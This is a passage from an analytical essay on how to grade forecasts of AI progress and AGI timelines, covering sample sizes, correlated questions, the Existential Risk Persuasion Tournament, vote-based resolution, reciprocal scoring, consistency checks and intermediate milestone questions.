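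The only revision so far is modest. Of the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered twice, 74% stayed within one level of their earlier forecast, 15% (roughly 40 people) rose by more than one level and 11% (roughly 29) fell by more than one. If rises and falls of that size were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would happen about one time in five, even if everyone had decided independently.

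The superforecasters started 0.36 levels below the experts and finished 0.17 below. If superforecasters regularly close such gaps, the direction of their revisions can be predicted from the earlier gap, which would show that they give the experts' views too little weight. A grader could test this by regressing the superforecasters' revisions on the earlier gaps, but would need many more than one observation. Members of the public had the largest gap and hardly moved, so forecasters don't always move toward the experts.

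If *λ* for AI forecasts were 0.5, as it is for the economists' consensus, a grader would need about 30 pairs of revisions for an 80% chance of detecting it. If it were 0.2, as for individual economists, the grader would need about 200. A quarterly survey would take nearly eight years to supply 30 pairs from a single question. Clements (1997), in *Evaluating the rationality of fixed-event forecasts*, suggests pooling revisions across several events when records are short. LEAP could do this by repeating a dozen questions with fixed dates, including the probability of AGI by 2030, 2035 and 2040. The same news would move many of the answers, so 12 questions would provide more evidence than one, but much less than 12 times as much.

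## What a short record can and cannot show

Testing LEAP's revisions for slow updating would take about 30 pairs. Tests that use outcomes usually need many more observations, and AI forecasting has only a handful of outcomes so far. A grader can calculate in advance how large a difference must be for a record of a given length to reveal it.

### How many questions a comparison needs

Suppose two people answer the same yes-or-no questions, and a grader subtracts one person's Brier score from the other's on each question. If the true average difference is *d* and the differences have standard deviation *s*, the grader needs

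*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × *s*² / *d*²

independent questions. The 1.96 keeps the chance of declaring a difference between two equally good forecasters at 5%. The 0.84 gives an 80% chance of finding a real difference, which statisticians call the test's *power*.

If two people forecast 70% and 60%, their scores differ by 0.07 if the event happens and 0.13 if it doesn't, so 0.15 is a plausible value of *s* for people who often disagree by more than 10 percentage points. The grader then needs about 440 questions to detect a true difference of 0.02, or about 110 to detect a difference of 0.04. This fits a rule of thumb in *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, by a participant in the Good Judgment Project, that it takes around 100 questions to separate consistently accurate people from lucky ones. The project needed nine months to collect enough questions.

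With 38 questions, the grader would detect a true difference of 0.02 only 13% of the time. At this sample size, a measured difference has to exceed 0.048 to be significant, so any significant result would overstate the true difference more than twofold.

Measuring calibration also takes a long record. A grader needs about 170 forecasts at 70% to tell whether those events happen 70% of the time or only 60%. Large forecasting platforms can supply that many. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about one million resolved questions, in which events happened about as often as the crowds had forecast. But the researchers found systematic errors in some highly consequential areas, so a good overall record doesn't guarantee good forecasts on the questions that matter most.

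A failure to find a difference can also be misread as evidence of equal skill. ForecastBench is a benchmark that compares AI forecasting systems with superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports a *p*-value of 0.41 for its test of whether one leading system was better than the superforecasters. That result is consistent with equal skill or with a small gap in either direction.

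Economists are short of data too. The Administration's 40 yearly forecasts of five-year growth cover 44 years, which contain only eight separate five-year periods. The overlap calculation gives the same answer, because overlap makes the variance of the mean error five times as large, so the 40 forecasts are equivalent to 40/5 = 8 independent ones. Short-horizon forecasts provide more data, but even if a question had appeared in all 230 rounds of the Survey of Professional Forecasters, the smallest Brier difference a grader could reliably detect would be about 0.03.

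### Questions that move together

These calculations assume that each question is a separate piece of evidence. If the score differences on any two questions have correlation *r*, the variance of their average is 1 + (*n* − 1)*r* times as large. The *n* questions then carry as much information as

*n* / [1 + (*n* − 1)*r*]

independent ones. This number is the *effective sample size*.

| Questions | *r* = 0 | *r* = 0.1 | *r* = 0.5 |
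|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 3.1 | 1.6 |
| 38 | 38 | 8.1 | 1.9 |
| 172 | 172 | 9.5 | 2.0 |
| 440 | 440 | 9.8 | 2.0 |

Adding more questions of the same kind soon stops helping, because the effective number of independent questions can never exceed 1/*r*, where *r* is the correlation between questions. With eight independent questions, the smallest Brier difference a grader can reliably detect is 0.15. With two, it is 0.30, which is more than the 0.25 gap between a perfect forecaster and someone who always says 50%.

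AI benchmarks are correlated because one good model raises the scores on many of them at once. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* notes that scores on FrontierMath and OSWorld closely track scores on three benchmarks related to AI research, and suggests that all five may reflect one underlying capability. A forecaster who underestimates the next model will be too low on all of them. Measurement errors add to the correlation when most results come from one programme, as Costa found for METR.

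In a test of bias, *r* is the correlation between the forecaster's errors, and in a comparison of two forecasters, it is the correlation between the differences in their scores. If both forecasters expected the same progress, a surprising model worsens both scores equally and doesn't affect the comparison. If one was more optimistic on every forecast, the surprise shifts all the differences in the same direction.

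A grader can't estimate *r* from one year of AI results, because that year's surprise affects all of them. Spreading the questions over unrelated subjects helps more than adding questions. If *r* = 0.5 within each subject, 36 questions on one subject give about as much information as two independent questions, while six questions on each of six unrelated subjects give about as much as ten.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

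The 2022 tournament spread its questions in this way, across AI, climate, nuclear weapons and biological threats. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that 80 superforecasters and 89 experts took part, working through four stages of individual forecasting and discussion. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved.

Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field were almost equally accurate. The best and worst groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, which was not statistically significant. Superforecasters and experts both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, at about the 3rd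 percentile, a gap wide enough to show up even in a short record.

On AI, both groups were too low. The institute reports the probability each group had given to the results that AI systems went on to achieve:

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
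| All four, if independent | 0.003% | 0.2% |
| All four, if one cause decides them all | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The last two rows treat each group as a single forecaster and show how much the correlation between results matters. If the results were independent, they would favour the experts over the superforecasters by 65 to 1. If one cause decided all four, the ratio would be less than 4 to 1. The Olympiad question also has an early-resolution problem, because a question about when AI will win gold can be resolved this soon only if AI wins. Without that question, the ratio is between 3 to 1 and 17 to 1.

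Correlation also weakens the evidence that people generally underestimate AI. All four outcomes were above the typical forecast. With unbiased forecasts, this would happen one time in 16 if the outcomes were independent, but one time in five if their correlation were 0.5.

The participants were too optimistic about climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters had given a median forecast of $4.50 and experts $3.50. Machines captured 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. Experts were closer on AI and superforecasters were closer on climate, so an overall score that shows the two groups level hides both differences.

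Individual participants failed to beat two mechanical rules, "no change" and "the current trend continues". The institute explains that many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen. On such questions a rule can do well for a long time and still be wrong. Sempere's *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI* gives the example of a catastrophe with a true chance of 2% a year. Until it happens, someone who always says 0% will have a better record than someone who correctly says 2%, and the catastrophe has an 82% chance of not happening within ten years. By the sample-size formula, the Brier score would need about 1,500 years to reliably favour the right forecaster, while the logarithmic score would do so at the first catastrophe.

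On the AI benchmarks, though, "no change" must have done very badly.

The median of the participants' forecasts was more accurate than a typical individual's forecast by about one standard deviation. There is weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, and no evidence that it beat trend extrapolation. The earlier comparison also gave no evidence that LEAP's experts beat METR's trend.

The correlations between accuracy on the resolved questions and forecasts of long-run risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. Near-term accuracy therefore did not show whose views about existential risk to trust, as the organisers had hoped it would.

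That test's result rules out a strong link between skill and views on risk, but the test could easily have missed a moderate one. With 169 people, a grader has at least an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.21 or more if the scores measure skill exactly. But with only 38 questions, luck can affect the scores a lot. If only a quarter of the variation in scores reflected lasting skill, a true correlation of 0.3 would show up as 0.15, and the test would detect it about half the time.

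The next questions resolve in 2030, including some on which the groups disagreed sharply. Superforecasters gave a 1% chance that Nick Bostrom would affirm by then that AGI exists, and experts gave 9%. A "yes" would favour the experts by 9 to 1, while a "no" would favour the superforecasters by only 1.09 to 1.

### From short-range skill to timelines

A short record can reasonably influence how much weight a forecaster's AGI date gets, because many dates rest on a growth rate that anyone can check within a year or two, as the Bio Anchors date did. A forecaster who gets that rate badly wrong will probably get the date wrong too, however good the rest of the argument is.

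Some longer-range forecasts have also come out well. In 2021 Kokotajlo wrote *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year story of the next five years. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) lists what it got right: chatbots, models that write notes to themselves as they reason, AI agents, and the size of the largest training run in 2024, about 5 × 10²⁵ operations. But this is one essay, and people remember it because it did well.

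The evidence on long-range forecasting in general is thin. Sempere quotes Philip Tetlock, who studied political experts for two decades and wrote in 2015 that there was no evidence anyone could predict geopolitical or economic events ten years ahead beyond the obvious. In Tetlock's earlier data, experts' accuracy fell toward chance for forecasts five years ahead. In a 2023 study, experts who forecast slow-moving political variables 25 years ahead had a seemingly excellent Brier score of 0.07, but someone who knew only that 8% of such events happen and forecast 8% every time would score about the same.

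Sempere also doubts that habits learned on short-range questions transfer to long-range ones. "Things will change more slowly than you think" is a good rule for questions about the next six months but may be a terrible one for the next 15 years, and forecasters who learned it from feedback may not know they are using it. Excellent short-range forecasters disagree about the long range. Samotsvety, Sempere's own forecasting group, was fairly confident of transformative change from AI, while the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament were much more sceptical.

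The subject of a forecast may matter as much as how far ahead it looks. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasting systems now match the best humans on ordinary questions, yet the best human and AI forecasters have both underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, these forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year. That miss could be chance, since 5% events happen one time in 20, and some of the experts Alexander consulted don't think there is a problem. But the repeated underestimates suggest that a good record on elections and wars isn't a strong reason to trust someone's forecasts of AI, even over a few months.

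Politics may also be replacing technology as the main influence on how AI develops. Nardo argues that the people with the best records earned them by extending trends in capability, and that this method can't answer questions such as whether the United States and China will negotiate over AI or how voters will react to job losses. In his 2021 essay, Kokotajlo was wrong mostly about such matters. He expected a large surge in AI propaganda, an internet split along ideological lines and AI that changed people's political views.

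The effect on a timeline depends on where the uncertainty lies. Suppose the technology could move a milestone's date by about two years either way, and governments could independently move it by three. The total uncertainty is √(2² + 3²), or 3.6 years. Perfect knowledge of the technology would reduce it only to 3 years. Nardo's evidence for the shift is partly impressionistic. One argument is that *AI 2027* was less precise than the 2021 essay despite a shorter horizon and a larger team, but wider ranges can also mean that the forecasters had learned to be less overconfident.

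The AI Digest survey is the most direct test. People who expected machines to outperform humans at every task only after 2030 did slightly better than the rest, but the difference was not statistically significant. One reason is that the two groups had similar expectations. Half of the respondents expected such machines by 2030 and 90% by 2040, so four-fifths of the later group still expected them within about 15 years, and very few respondents had long timelines.

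Epoch AI points to a deeper reason. Two people can agree about next year's benchmark scores and disagree by decades about AGI, because one thinks the benchmarks measure progress toward it and the other doesn't. Epoch AI's examples are Lifland and Ege Erdil, a founder of the AI company Mechanize who has argued publicly for timelines of several decades. A result can favour one of them only in proportion to how differently they forecast it:

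odds after the result = odds before × (probability the first gave to the result / probability the second gave to it).

If both camps gave a benchmark score the same probability, seeing that score does not change the odds between them, and a thousand such questions would not help. Questions about revenue, jobs or the speed of research would probably divide the camps more than questions about benchmark scores do.

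### A later vote as the outcome

Since AGI dates may take decades to resolve, several organisations have looked for something else to score. LEAP uses a vote. It asks for the probability that more than half of its panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and for the year in which they will do so. It defines AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks, and costs no more than five times as much as the human labour.

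The Forecasting Research Institute reports that in spring 2026 the median expert gave an 80% chance that this would happen by 2100 and, if it did, a median date of 2050. A grader has to multiply the 80% by the 50% chance that the date falls by 2050, which gives about a 40% chance of a majority vote by then. The chance reaches 50% around 2057. These figures are approximate because the two medians may come from different people.

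Relying on a vote assumes that future panelists will recognise AGI when it exists, vote honestly and be similar to today's panelists. A panelist who forecast an early date has some reason to vote "yes" early. If support for "AGI exists" rises by ten percentage points a year, a change in membership that adds five points moves the official date six months earlier.

Economics offers some support for the method. A committee of economists at the National Bureau of Economic Research sets the official dates of American recessions, and forecasters have treated its judgements as the outcome for decades. The committee can be slow. For example, it announced in December 2008 that a recession had begun a year earlier. But unlike LEAP's panel, its members work from published monthly statistics and don't grade their own forecasts.

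A dispute in 2025 showed how easily people can mistake a forecast of a vote for a probability. In its first survey, LEAP described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress and asked what percentage of panelists would choose each, at the end of 2030, as the best match for reality. The average expert answered 23% for rapid progress. Murphy and colleagues' report presented this as a 23% chance that progress would be rapid. Readers objected that the question was about the share of votes. The institute has since changed the wording to describe the figure as the share of panelists whom experts expect to choose "rapid".

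A forecaster's best answer can differ a lot from the probability they give to rapid progress. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance of rapid progress, that 90% of panelists would vote "rapid" if it happened, and that 10% would if it didn't. LEAP scores this question by squared error, so their best answer is the average share, 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 10% = 26%. Under absolute error, it would be the median share, 10%. A reader also can't infer a forecaster's beliefs from the answer alone. Someone who is certain that the panel will split evenly should answer 50%, and so should someone who expects a unanimous panel but thinks either verdict is equally likely.

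The institute defended the format by saying that it can score the answers, and that a forecast of the panel's view separates the panel from its most stubborn members. That is a fair defence of the question but not of its original wording, which some panelists probably misread as well. One superforecaster admitted misreading it. One critic suggested asking first for the forecaster's own probability, then for the chance that each scenario will be the panel's most common choice. The grader could score only the second answer, but readers would know what the forecaster believed.

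### Predicting the other group

Reciprocal scoring grades forecasts without using the outcome. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes that organisers recruit forecasters with strong records, divide them into independent teams, and reward each person for coming close to the other team's median. If everyone expects the others to work hard and report honestly, the best way to predict that median is to work out the true answer.

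Forecasters could also coordinate on an answer that takes no effort. Karger and colleagues illustrate this with three people forecasting pandemic deaths over the next century, who win a prize if they agree. They could all enter zero without any research. But if the others know that one of them always does the research, they can match that person only by doing it too. The scheme therefore needs at least some forecasters whom everyone trusts to do the research.

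It also needs errors that the forecasters don't share. In the paper's model, each person cares about the truth with weight *α* and about matching the others with weight *π*. The best forecast is

*f* = (*α* × best estimate of the truth + *π* × expected average of the others) / (*α* + *π*).

If everyone's information is independent and right on average, the two estimates are the same and an honest forecast gets the best score. Suppose instead that a superforecaster in 2022 gave AI a 30% chance of Olympiad gold by 2025 and knew that the others would say about 2.3%. With *π* three times *α*, that person would report 9%. To get the best reciprocal score, they would report 2.3%, and their better forecast of 30% would go unreported.

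The paper recognises this danger but replies that forecasters with strong records won't be biased in a predictable way. The record on AI makes that hard to accept. The paper also argues that forecasters should use their private information, because if each member of a 50-person team has a 10% chance of finding some fact, there is only a 0.5% chance that the whole team misses it. That reasoning works for an obscure article but not for the test results of an unreleased AI model, which outsiders have no chance of finding.

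Karger and colleagues tested the method on questions that did have answers. In June 2021 they asked 1,284 people to forecast ten quantities for the end of that month, including COVID-19 cases, temperatures and oil prices. They told one group that the most accurate forecasters by Brier score would win prizes, and another that the prizes would go to those closest to a panel of superforecasters. A control group had no incentive to be accurate. Errors are in standard deviations relative to the control group's average, so lower is better:

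| Group | Median error, central forecasts | Median error, whole distributions |
|---|---|---|
| Control | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Reciprocal scoring | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Brier score | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Superforecasters | −0.87 | −0.82 |

On central forecasts, reciprocal scoring did not differ significantly from the Brier score (*p* = 0.40). On whole distributions it did somewhat worse (*p* = 0.03). Both methods beat the control group. With about 425 people in each group, the study could reliably detect a gap of about 0.19 standard deviations between the scoring methods. The Brier group's advantage over the control group on central forecasts was no larger than that, so reciprocal scoring could have lost some of the benefit without the study detecting it.

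The study is good evidence that people try harder when they expect a score, but weaker evidence about AGI. The forecasts reached less than four weeks ahead, participants could look up current values, and the superforecasters they had to match were known to be good at such questions. In a second study, two teams of a dozen skilled forecasters estimated how various American policies would affect COVID-19 deaths, and the teams largely agreed. The researchers argue that the resulting recommendations hold up in hindsight, but nobody can observe deaths under policies that governments didn't adopt.

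Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, recommend adding such measures to ordinary scoring and accept that the gains may be modest and confined to forecasts one to five years ahead. Within that range, reciprocal scoring is most useful for encouraging effort and for finding where two groups disagree. Its scores shouldn't count as evidence that either group is right.

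### Checking forecasts against one another

A grader can find some errors with no outcome and no panel, because probabilities have to fit together. The chance of AGI by 2030 can't exceed the chance by 2035. If a forecaster says 70% for an event and 50% for the same event not happening, the two should add up to 100%. The statistician Bruno de Finetti proved that repairing this kind of fault improves the total Brier score whatever happens. Taking 10 points off each figure, for instance, gives these totals:

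| Forecast (event, no event) | Total Brier score if it happens | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 70%, 50% | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| 60%, 40% | 0.32 | 0.72 |

Correcting a logically impossible forecast is one of the few ways to guarantee an improvement without any knowledge of the world. Such forecasts are common enough to matter. In the reciprocal-scoring experiment, Karger and colleagues excluded 72 of the 1,479 people who completed the survey for giving logically impossible forecasts on at least two of the ten questions.

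Another check is to compare answers to questions that should have the same answer. AI researchers' forecast dates for automating all tasks and all occupations were decades apart. In a survey that the Forecasting Research Institute published in 2023, the median estimate of the risk of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when the question asked for a percentage. When it asked for odds and gave examples of rare events, such as being struck by lightning, the median was one in 15 million. The format changed the median by a factor of 750,000, so neither version measures a stable belief, and a grader should hesitate to score either.

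The same method works on related forecasts of quantities. The LEAP experts' median forecast for the longest 80% METR time horizon of 2026 was 3.4 hours, which implied a doubling about every seven months. Their median forecast for when the time horizon would reach eight hours was 2030. Going from 3.4 hours to eight takes only 1.2 doublings, so reaching eight in mid-2030 would mean a doubling time of nearly three years after 2026, about five times as long as the one implied for 2026. The superforecasters' median of 2028 implies a doubling time of about 15 months.

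These answers are consistent if progress slows sharply at the start of 2027, but a forecaster who expects that should be able to say why. More likely, many panelists answered the two questions separately. A survey that showed them the implied growth rate would let them correct either answer.

Checking forecasts for consistency removes careless errors, but it can't settle disagreements between careful people. Someone who gives AGI a 0.1% chance in every period and someone who gives it 99% can both be consistent.

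### Ladders of intermediate questions

The remaining approach is to choose nearer questions whose answers should change people's minds about the distant one. The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI risk. The concerned group gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100, and the sceptical group gave 0.12%. Together they looked for questions that would resolve by 2030 and whose answers would change their estimates the most.

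To bring the sceptics up to 20%, the answers to such questions would have to be about 200 times as likely on the concerned group's view as on the sceptics' own. That would take five independent answers, each three times as likely on the concerned view. If the correlation between answers were 0.5, five would carry less information than two independent ones.

A ladder assumes that its nearer events lie on the path to the distant one, and that forecasters will update as they said they would. The grader can check the second assumption. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI by 2035 a 20% chance and gives a 30% chance that AI will complete software projects lasting several weeks by 2028. The forecaster also says that the chance of AGI would rise to 50% if AI did this and fall to 7% if it didn't. These forecasts are consistent, because 0.3 × 50% + 0.7 × 7% is about 20%. If AI then completes such projects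 and the forecaster moves only to 25%, the conditional forecast may have been careless, the forecaster may be resisting the evidence, or other news may have arrived in the meantime. The grader should ask for a written explanation before deciding.

People haven't shown that they are good at conditional forecasts, though, and AI systems may be worse. Alexander reports that about a year earlier the Forecasting Research Institute had found AI forecasters significantly less accurate on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Its researchers are studying the problem with *Freeciv*, a free version of the strategy game *Civilization*. They can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what follows, which nobody can do with the real economy. Skill at forecasting a game may not carry over, but the experiment can at least show whether forecasters confuse what will happen if a decision is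 made with what that decision would cause.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), concludes that the field has too few resolved forecasts to measure calibration, and recommends forecasting tournaments on intermediate milestones. It also suggests milestones that should make governments reconsider their plans, such as AI completing software projects of several weeks by itself, or substantially automating more than half of AI research. Both could also serve as intermediate milestones for forecasters, if people agreed beforehand on how to measure them.

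When no single question captures a milestone, Sempere points to a method from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank. It combines several overlapping questions into one index, so that a flaw in any one definition matters less. But writing the extra questions costs money, and the boredom of answering a dozen nearly identical questions may lower the quality of the forecasts.

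A ladder made only of benchmark scores would repeat the weaknesses of the existing record, because the scores would rise together and people with different timelines would often agree about them. Nardo's list suggests adding questions about whether the United States and China open negotiations over AI, whether job losses set off a political backlash, and whether tension over Taiwan interrupts the supply of chips. Each question would need a precise definition and a deadline in the next year or two. Some of the outcomes would depend on one another, but they would depend less on the next model release than benchmark scores do, and they cover the subjects AI forecasters have predicted worst.
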